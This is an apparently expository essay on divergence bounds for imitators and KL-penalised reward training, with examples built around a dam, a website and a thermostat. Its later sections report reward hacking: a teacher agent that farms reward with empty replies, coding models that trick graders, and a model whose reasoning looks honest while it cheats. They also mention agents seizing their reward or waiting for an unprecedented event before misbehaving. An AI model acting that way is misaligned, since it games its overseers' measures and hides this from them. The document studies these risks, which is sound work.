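Most accidental errors would do much less damage. The imitator might open a gate a minute late, or choose the left gate when the operator would have chosen the right. The chance of a flood would reach the limit of 0.095 only if every error caused one, which is improbable for accidents but not for errors that an optimiser has chosen.

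The calculation also assumes that the imitator is accurate after every history, but its training data cover only situations the operator got into. After one mistake, the water may reach a level the operator never allowed, and the imitator has no examples to follow. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the standard result that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. At the dam, an imitator that gets everything wrong after its first mistake makes about 4.9 wrong decisions in an average shift, compared with 0.1 if it recovers immediately.

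The bound on a single event hardly changes, because the chance of ever leaving the operator's path is still at most about 0.1. So the missing examples make bad shifts worse but not much more common.

KL divergence builds up more simply. By the chain rule, an average of 0.0001 nats per decision comes to 0.01 nats over 100.

### Rare events

If the operator floods the valley in one shift out of a million, a total variation distance of 0.071 allows the imitator to flood it in about 7% of shifts. A divergence of 0.01 nats gives a much tighter limit. It requires the two-outcome divergence d(p‖q) to be at most 0.01, and with q at one in a million, the largest p that satisfies this is about 0.00157, or 0.16%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that no formula gives this p exactly, but a computer can find it numerically, and the resulting bound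 is always at least as tight as Pinsker's.

The flood can still become almost 1,600 times as likely. Raising a rare event's probability from q to p requires a divergence of roughly p ln(p/q) − p nats, which depends on q only through a logarithm. A one-in-a-billion event can therefore reach 0.08%, half the probability that the one-in-a-million event can reach, even though it started out a thousand times rarer.

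These figures also depend on the direction of the divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that training an imitator can usually be expected to make only D(operator‖imitator) small. That divergence averages over what the operator does, so things that only the imitator would do barely affect it. If it is 0.01 nats, a flood that the operator would cause with a probability of one in a million can have a probability of 1% under the imitator, and so can a flood that the operator would never cause.

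| What the owners know | Limit for a one-in-a-million event | Limit for an event the operator never causes |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| D(imitator‖operator) is at most 0.01 nats, using Pinsker | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| D(imitator‖operator) is at most 0.01 nats, solved numerically | 0.16% | 0 |
| D(operator‖imitator) is at most 0.01 nats, solved numerically | 1.0% | 1.0% |

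For catastrophes, then, the useful guarantee limits how many times likelier an action can become. That guarantee is hard to get from an ordinary imitator in unfamiliar situations, where it has learned too little to rule out actions that the person would never take.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of each action the person might take. It starts with a list of policies the person might be following, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities whenever it sees the person act. A policy counts as plausible if its current probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and every more probable policy, where α is a small number that the designers choose.

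The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to decide. Suppose there are two plausible candidates for the dam operator. One keeps the gates shut with probability 0.7 and opens them with probability 0.3, while the other does each with probability 0.5. The imitator then keeps the gates shut with probability 0.5, opens them with probability 0.3, and asks the operator with probability 0.2. If any plausible candidate would never press the emergency release, the imitator never presses it without asking.

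As long as the person's true policy is among the plausible candidates, the imitator's own probability of choosing an action can't exceed the person's. The person can also choose that action when the imitator asks them to decide. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the person in charge. Because this limits the ratio, an action the person never takes still has probability zero.

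Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If the list contains |A| possible actions and gives the true policy a prior probability w, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

They also prove that the true policy stays plausible at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Call this event G. Their Theorem 5 then limits the probability of any event B in the first t steps, given that B has probability q when the person makes every decision:

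P(B and G) ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s / (27q)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3q^(1/3)))]³

The theorem requires the true policy to be on the list. It also requires that neither the environment nor the person reacts to whether the imitator or the person chose an action, and that B depends only on actions and observations, not on who chose the actions. We add α/w to the bound to cover cases where the true policy drops out of the plausible set.

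Unlike most earlier theory, the result doesn't require an environment that restarts. A driving system that gets a new car after every crash can learn from its crashes, but a system that controls a dam can't learn from repeated failures because there is only one dam.

### Three fussy clients

The paper tests the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. A client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of probabilities as under the client's preferred one.

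Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. At most steps no client wants a restaurant and every candidate does nothing, so the imitator has no reason to ask. Clients make about 12,300 requests per run, and the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of them. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible candidates gave a particular recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, but the imitator cautiously used the lowest candidate value, 0.11.

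The experiment went far better than the theorem guarantees. The value of s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with 17 actions, the paper's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal priors for all the candidates. The bound in Theorem 5 then falls below 1 only if the employee would cause the event with a probability of less than about 1 in 10 to the power 27 billion billion, so it gives no information about a one-in-a-million event. It is much more useful for events that the employee would never cause, because the bound is then zero, which leaves only α/w, or about five chances in a billion.

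Twenty successful runs are also modest evidence, since at 95% confidence they are consistent with losing a client in up to 14% of runs. The true policy was on the list by design, whereas Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real person will always differ somewhat from any computer model of them.

Some restriction on the candidates seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the paper's algorithm asks at a rate that falls towards zero, and its performance approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to environments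 with infinitely many states and some irreversible actions.

Nobody has yet built the 2022 imitator at a useful scale. Keeping track of every candidate policy takes too much computation, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls finding a practical approximation an open problem. It suggests that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities.

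### How many shifts are enough

More data can bring an ordinary imitator closer to the operator, and Foster and colleagues give a bound on how quickly. Suppose the operator's policy is one of N candidates, and training picks the candidate that gives the highest probability to n recorded shifts. Let P and Q be the operator's and the imitator's distributions over whole shifts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between them, which is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all shifts x, is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n. The total variation distance is at most the square root of this sum.

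With a million candidates and 95% confidence, 10,000 shifts guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.058. Reducing the distance to 0.01 takes about 336,000 shifts, and reducing it to one in a million takes 34 trillion. If the operator always does the same thing in the same situation, a sharper bound from Foster and colleagues reduces the last figure to 140 million. The number of decisions per shift doesn't appear in these formulas, but it can matter indirectly if longer shifts require more candidates.

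The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where none is. They prove that for any next-token method, which learns to predict one step at a time, the gap between the trained model and the best available candidate can grow in proportion to sequence length. Other methods can in principle avoid this growth, given enough computation.

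Testing the finished imitator has similar limits. If it works 10,000 test shifts without a flood, the owners can be 95% confident that it floods the valley in fewer than about 3 shifts out of 10,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million shifts without a flood. Even a test that could detect any departure from the operator's behaviour would miss some imitators. An imitator that departs in one shift out of 100,000 has a 90% chance of passing a 10,000-shift test, but it would depart about ten times over a million shifts.

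A longer test can detect smaller mismatches, but no test is long enough to detect them all. The owners can be sure of exact equality only if it follows from how the system works, as it does for an imitator that hands every decision to the operator and saves no labour. The operator's own record is limited in the same way, since 10,000 past shifts without a flood are also consistent with a rate of 3 floods in 10,000 shifts.

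## Almost equal on purpose: a language model held near its base model

The imitator at the dam departs from the operator only by accident. Developers of language models often depart from a baseline on purpose. They start with a base model, which they have trained to predict human text, and train it further to write text that earns a high reward. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which ones people prefer. It makes mistakes, so a response can earn a high reward without being any good. To limit the damage, developers subtract a penalty for diverging from the base model. Training then maximises

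E_P[r] − β D(P‖Q),

where P is the trained model's distribution over responses, Q is the base model's, E_P[r] is the average reward under P, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As at the dam, divergences here are in nats.

The best possible solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response x by e^(r(x)/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and one response's reward is two points higher than another's, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 7.4. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 55.

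Accidental errors occur where the training data are thin, and most do little harm. Reward training makes the model diverge from its base model where doing so earns the most reward, so if the reward model overrates some kind of response, the trained model will diverge by producing more of it.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures where a 32-billion-parameter model differs from its base model after reward training on tasks with checkable answers. It compares the two models at every token (a word or piece of a word) in the trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems. With one training method, their probabilities for the next token were almost the same at more than 83% of positions, even though that method has no KL penalty. With a stricter method, they were almost the same at over 98%. The differences were largest, on average, at the start of a response, where the model settles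 on an approach. When the base model wrote the answers but the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

### The most a nat can buy

For a well-behaved reward, the divergence limits how much the average reward can rise. Let R be the base distribution reweighted by e^(λr), for any positive number λ, so that R(x) = Q(x)e^(λr(x)) / E_Q[e^(λr)]. KL divergence is never negative, so

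0 ≤ D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) − λE_P[r] + ln E_Q[e^(λr)].

Suppose rewards under the base model have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The last term is then λm + λ²σ²/2, and rearranging gives

E_P[r] − m ≤ D(P‖Q)/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every λ. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2D(P‖Q))/σ, which gives

E_P[r] − m ≤ σ√(2D(P‖Q)).

The reweighted distribution R reaches this limit, so no tighter bound exists for normal rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and points out that a better training algorithm can't exceed it.

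A divergence of 1 nat can therefore raise the average reward by 1.41 standard deviations, and 10 nats can raise it by 4.47. The gain per nat is largest at small divergences: 0.01 nats can raise the average by 0.14 standard deviations, a tenth of the gain from a full nat. At zero divergence the gain is zero, as follows from the data-processing argument.

The exact gain for a given penalty is also easy to find. For the best solution, the log-ratio of P to Q is r/β minus a constant. Averaging it under P, then under Q, and subtracting gives

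E_P[r] − E_Q[r] = β (D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P)).

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this without any assumption about the tails. They also show how to estimate the best trade-off between reward and divergence before any training, using only the base model's responses. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of this best trade-off on a safety task and a summarisation task.

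### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root bound fails if very high rewards aren't rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that a model can then reach any average reward, however high, with a divergence from the base model as close to zero as we like.

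Suppose a language model writes posts for a website, and its reward is each post's advertising revenue in pence. Under the base model, every post earns at least 1p, the chance of earning more than t pence is 1/t², and the average is 2p. Choose a large cut-off t and raise the chance of exceeding it from 1/t² to 1/√t, leaving the relative probabilities of posts on each side of the cut-off unchanged. Posts above the cut-off earn 2t pence on average, so they contribute about 2√t pence to the average for all posts. The divergence from the base model is roughly (1/√t)(1.5 ln t − 1), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

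| Cut-off | Chance of exceeding it, base model | Chance after the change | Divergence (nats) | Average revenue per post | Largest possible gain from the same divergence if rewards were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.128 | £2.02 | 0.51σ |
| £10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | £20.02 | 0.20σ |
| £1 million | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 0.01% | 0.0027 | £200.02 | 0.07σ |

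In each row, the divergence is smaller than in the row above, and average revenue is about ten times as high. At exactly zero divergence, average revenue drops back to 2p. So when the reward is heavy-tailed, keeping the divergence small doesn't limit how far a system can move the average unless the divergence is exactly zero.

The general proof raises the tail's probability to c/t instead, for any constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/Q(r > t)). Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

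The website's owner may care about something other than revenue, such as accuracy. If accuracy scores have a normal distribution under the base model, the square-root bound also applies to them. In the last row, average accuracy can't change by more than 0.07 standard deviations in either direction, even though revenue is 10,000 times as high. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the reward rises without limit and the owner gets nothing more of what they wanted. The name comes from Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

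They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found one that scored only a couple of points more than an ordinary response. The string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. If rewards were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average reward by more than five standard deviations.

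The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and other tasks have other rewards. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, where the natural reward is profit and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would restore a bound, but the system would ignore very large gains and losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives extra weight to outcomes that have become many times more likely. In the website example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 nats in the first row to 18.4 in the last, so limiting it would rule out the later rows. The paper's guarantee covers some heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as the website's.

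Light tails don't make a mistaken reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is true quality plus an independent, light-tailed error, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise average quality as far as we like. But errors are probably not independent of quality in practice. Suppose quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large random errors on responses with quality between −1 and 1 but none on the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the very highest rewards go to mediocre responses that it has overrated, so selecting for ever higher rewards never brings average quality much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. It is in fact 1, because a response of quality 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach any given reward.)

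### Picking the best of n

Developers can also optimise a reward without further training. They draw n responses from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. To find the divergence, replace each response by its rank u, the share of base-model responses that earn less than it does. Under the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from a single rank is

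∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Mroueh uses the data-processing inequality to show that the responses can't diverge by more than the ranks do, because the same rule turns a rank into a response whether the rank came from one draw or from the best of 16.

Many papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely responses. The best of n is the better response with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, as with most long texts.

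If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 samples averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, close to the limit of 1.92 for a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on both of their tasks.

Best-of-n has a safety advantage that its divergence doesn't show. With 16 draws, no response can become more than 16 times as likely. A one-in-a-million response stays below 16 in a million, whereas a model limited only by the same divergence, 1.84 nats, could produce it 16.5% of the time. On the website, the best of 16 posts earns about 7p on average. The model in the first row of the table earns £2.02 with a fourteenth of the divergence.

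### When the base model is itself a copy

So far the base model has been the standard of good behaviour. In practice it imitates people whose behaviour developers have some reason to trust, and its behaviour can differ from theirs. Cohen and colleagues examine this difference in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, presented at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI.

They first observe that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so a system can be close to an imitator that is close to the operator and still be far from the operator. Suppose the dam operator never presses the emergency release, and the imitator presses it in 0.5% of decisions. The operator's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats. A reward-trained system that simply copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operator, because the system sometimes presses the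 release and the operator never does.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every policy a computer program could follow. Each policy's prior weight halves for every extra bit in its program, so simple policies start out more probable, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches people act. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the policies. Let U be the reward-trained agent's utility function, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. The theorem states that for any value v below the best achievable expected utility, some policy scores higher than v and has a divergence from the imitator, over the whole of the agent's remaining life, of less than

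K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d bits.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The published statement divides by the logarithm of 2, which its proof doesn't support. Measuring in bits avoids the problem.)

The proof pairs every program with a twin that acts identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores higher than v and follows it. These instructions add Δ bits to the program, so the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions before E, so data from that period cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, twins hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives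 it, so the divergence is at most Δ bits.

If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the switch would add at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, to the agent's divergence from the base model. This increase happens only once, however long the agent then follows the new policy. The agent can also keep its allowed divergence in reserve by imitating people perfectly until something unprecedented happens, much as Filan's hypothetical system behaves well until day 50.

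The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can help only by using up the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because every time step is new when it arrives, and some very late steps, such as step 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions.

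The theorem shows that high-scoring policies exist close to the imitator, not that training will find one. The result is alarming only if the highest-scoring policies are bad, for example because the surest way to keep the reward high is to seize control of it. Real networks also aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, and no computer can run the theorem's imitator exactly. Still, the reason for the result is ordinary. An optimiser can look for the highest-reward action among those that an imitator has learned too little to rule out.

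A limit on total variation distance would be worse, even if the base model imitated the trusted person perfectly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy within such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. If it raised any other action's probability, it could gain reward and stay within the limit by moving a little of that probability to an optimal action. Suppose the operator keeps the gates shut 70% of the time and opens them the other 30%, and a faulty reward makes the emergency release the optimal action. With a limit of 0.01, the system presses the release 1% of the time. Any finite limit on its KL divergence from the operator would rule this out, because the operator never presses the release.

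### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. A third model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. The agent was therefore given a limit of either 10 or 20 nats of total divergence from the base model per conversation, and its network set how much of the remainder to use on each token.

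The agent, in the role of teacher, learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the rating model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Since empty turns use very few tokens, the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation ended. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. Further silence added very little, because after several empty turns the base model gives another one a high probability. With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for even more turns. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that, and the agent stayed silent only some of the time.

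GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first teacher in each pair, with margins of error of about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

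The silence also illustrates that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A model that always behaves in some way diverges by 10 nats from one that behaves that way in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the base model imitates, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base model.

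Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. When the researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens but kept the same limit on total divergence, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Because the average divergence per token fell even though the effect persisted, they advise developers to monitor total divergence instead.

These results come from seven training runs, one of which was discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. They support the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, while diverging little from the original imitator. They don't test the claim that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly, since silence would be simple whatever the reward. Mixtral dates from 2023, so both the model and its judge are far weaker than 2026 systems.

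### Newer and larger models

Later experiments have used larger models and more realistic tasks, though none repeats the teacher experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems. The models could earn the reward by tricking the grader instead of solving the problem. The instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them. The penalty strengths were 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat in most settings.

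The penalty also seemed to affect what a 32-billion-parameter model wrote before answering. With the strongest penalty, it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated, possibly because the original model rarely wrote about cheating and the penalty therefore discouraged such reasoning. If so, the penalty can leave cheating in place while hiding it from people who read the reasoning.

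A heavy enough penalty does stop the cheating. In similar coding experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty cheated in 49.8% of its responses when given the same prompt as in training. Strengthening the penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning anything useful, and its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

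*ARMOR* (2026) describes the same dilemma in training for reasoning. A moderate penalty only delayed instability in training, while a very strong one discouraged good and bad changes alike. The paper's explanation is close to that of Cohen and colleagues. D(trained‖base) is large when the trained model does things that are improbable under the base model, but it needn't be large when the trained model abandons most of what the base model does and keeps a few shortcuts that the base model already used.

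Some developers now leave the penalty out. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had one, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs from 2025 that succeeded without one. One of those runs computed the reward with rules instead of a learned model, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. The same paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a model can follow a mistaken reward but doesn't correct the mistake.

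A KL penalty is still useful when the reward model is an ordinary learned one. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on such a reward did much better with the penalty than without it. The paper's solution is to retrain the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses, which made the penalty unnecessary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging several reward models also helps, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models.

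### A more cautious base model

Cohen and colleagues would change the base model instead. They propose measuring divergence from the imitator that asks for help, whose probability for an action is never higher than the trusted person's as long as the person's policy is among its candidates. Writing C for the cautious imitator and T for the trusted person,

D(P‖C) ≥ D(P‖T),

because lowering the probabilities in the denominator can only raise the log-ratio. Any agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person too, and anything the person would never do has probability zero.

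The guarantee is weaker for actions the person would rarely take. An agent within 10 nats of the person could still take a one-in-a-million action about 76% of the time, so the allowance also has to be small, no matter how good the base model is.

An agent may be unable to meet a small allowance without help from a person. In the dam example with two candidate policies, the cautious imitator's probabilities added up to 0.8. An agent that always makes its own decision therefore diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision. If the candidates disagreed that much throughout a shift of 100 decisions, the total would be at least 22 nats, more than either allowance in the teacher experiment. The agent would have to hand some decisions to a person, so someone must be available to make them.

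Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. A reader of a forum post about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues objected that people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps towards it, so a reward may be a better guide in new situations than past behaviour. Another reader argued that wherever we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably also work out what normal behaviour would look like there. A KL penalty depends only on how improbable an output is under the base model, so it can't distinguish a strange but effective treatment from a strange way to get a high score from the reward model.

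## A fixed environment: a thermostat and a timer

The imitator at the dam and the trained language models only came close to their baselines. Even behaviour that matches its baseline exactly in one environment may not match it in another.

Suppose a room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the outside air, and running its heater for one minute an hour keeps it 1°C warmer. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room falls slightly below 20°C and off when it rises slightly above. The outside air is always 5°C, so the heater runs for 15 minutes an hour. Someone copies the switching times into a timer, which has no sensor and repeats them every hour. The timer is the baseline, and the two devices produce the same trajectory.

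Then the air outside drops to −5°C. The thermostat runs the heater for 25 minutes an hour and still holds the room at 20°C. The timer keeps running the heater for 15 minutes an hour, so the room settles at 10°C.

| Air outside | Thermostat, minutes per hour | Room with thermostat | Timer, minutes per hour | Room with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 5 | 20°C | 15 | 30°C |
| 5°C | 15 | 20°C | 15 | 20°C |
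| −5°C | 25 | 20°C | 15 | 10°C |
| −45°C | 60 | 15°C | 15 | −30°C |

At 5°C the divergence between the trajectories is zero, so the gas bill and the chance of a burst pipe are the same with either device. At −5°C the devices have no trajectory in common, so the divergence is infinite and the data-processing inequality puts no limit on how much the outcomes can differ.

The theorem holds in both environments. If P and Q match on trajectories in an environment μ, they also match on outcomes in μ. But if they match on trajectories at 5°C, their outcomes may still differ at −5°C.

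### Histories that never happen

The gap comes from what a match leaves undetermined. Let h be a history up to the moment of a choice, and a the action that follows. If the trajectories match, adding up all those that begin with h gives P(h) = Q(h), and adding up those that begin with h and then a gives P(h, a) = Q(h, a). Writing π for the suspect's policy and π₀ for the baseline's,

P(h) π(a | h) = P(h, a) = Q(h, a) = Q(h) π₀(a | h).

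If P(h) is positive, dividing by it gives π(a | h) = π₀(a | h). If P(h) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 whatever the policies do after h. So if the trajectories match, the policies must agree on every history with positive probability, but they can differ on the others.

With the air at 5°C, the room never falls to 12°C, so the match doesn't show what either device would do at that temperature. A history can also have probability zero because of the policy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls a history impossible for an agent if it includes an action the agent would never take. A history in which the room is cold and the heater stays off all day is impossible for the thermostat in any weather. Someone would have to override the switch to find out what the thermostat would do next.

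A match carries over to a new environment if every history that the baseline could reach there was also possible in the old one, because the policies already agree on all of those histories. For example, if two devices match in a climate where any sequence of days at 5°C and −5°C can occur, they also match in a climate where the −5°C days are more common.

The argument holds only if the behaviour matches the baseline exactly. Suppose a device copies the thermostat except when it is −5°C outside, when it behaves like the timer. The total variation distance between a day with this device and a day with the thermostat is 0.001 if one day in 1,000 is that cold, and 0.5 if half of all days are.

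### Optimisation as robustness

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. On this definition, the thermostat was optimising all along, and the timer was optimising less, or not at all.

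One of the essay's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 halfway through, the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. This program doesn't recover from every change, though, since overwriting the estimate with −5 would send it to the negative root.

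The thermostat's basin has an edge too. Running constantly, the heater keeps the room 60°C warmer than the air outside, so the thermostat can hold the room at 20°C only if the outside temperature is −40°C or higher.

By this definition, the room with the timer is also an optimising system. Suppose someone opens a window until the room has cooled to 12°C, then shuts it, and the gap between the room's temperature and the temperature it settles at halves every four hours. If it is 5°C outside, the room with the timer warms to 16°C after four hours and 18°C after eight. With the thermostat, the heater stays on and the room reaches 20°C in 57 minutes. Both rooms recover from an open window, but only the thermostat's room holds its temperature when the weather changes.

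Flint has a similar pair of examples. In the first, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom by itself. The second adds a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom. The robot may have nothing to do, but it would lift the ball over a barrier if someone built one, so the valley with the robot is the stronger optimising system. Yet as long as nobody builds a barrier, the robot behaves like a switched-off one, and by the data-processing argument it has no optimisation power over the ball.

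Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is, while Flint looks at what would happen after a disturbance. A forum reply in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* applies Flint's test to language models. It calls raw base models less optimiser-like because a different opening prompt radically changes what they do.

### Would the device adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because a wider pipe wouldn't change the rock. The paper criticises Orseau and colleagues' approach because it considers only what a system actually does, and so could count the rock as an agent.

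Their main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time and the mouse knows this, the mouse goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time.

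We can add a clockwork mouse that always goes right. Suppose a sign on the wall shows which side usually has the cheese, and the living mouse follows it. As long as the sign points right, the two mice behave identically. When the cheese moves and the sign changes, the clockwork mouse's success rate falls to 30%. The living mouse hasn't changed its policy in the sense used here, because a policy specifies what to do after every history, including those with a different sign. The two policies differed from the start, but only in what they do after histories that the original environment never produced.

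The thermostat fails this test. Kenton and colleagues imagine rewiring a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. The timer also fails on its own but counts as an agent together with the process that created it, since whoever programmed it would have chosen different times for a different heater. So this definition doesn't separate the thermostat from the timer, although Flint's does.

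The rewired heater also shows that robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. With the air outside at 5°C, the timer would now cool the room to −10°C, while the thermostat would never switch off and would make the room far colder. Flint acknowledges that flipping one bit in the robot's memory might similarly stop it working or reverse its goal. We can call the thermostat more robust overall only if we decide that changes in the weather matter more than changes in the wiring.

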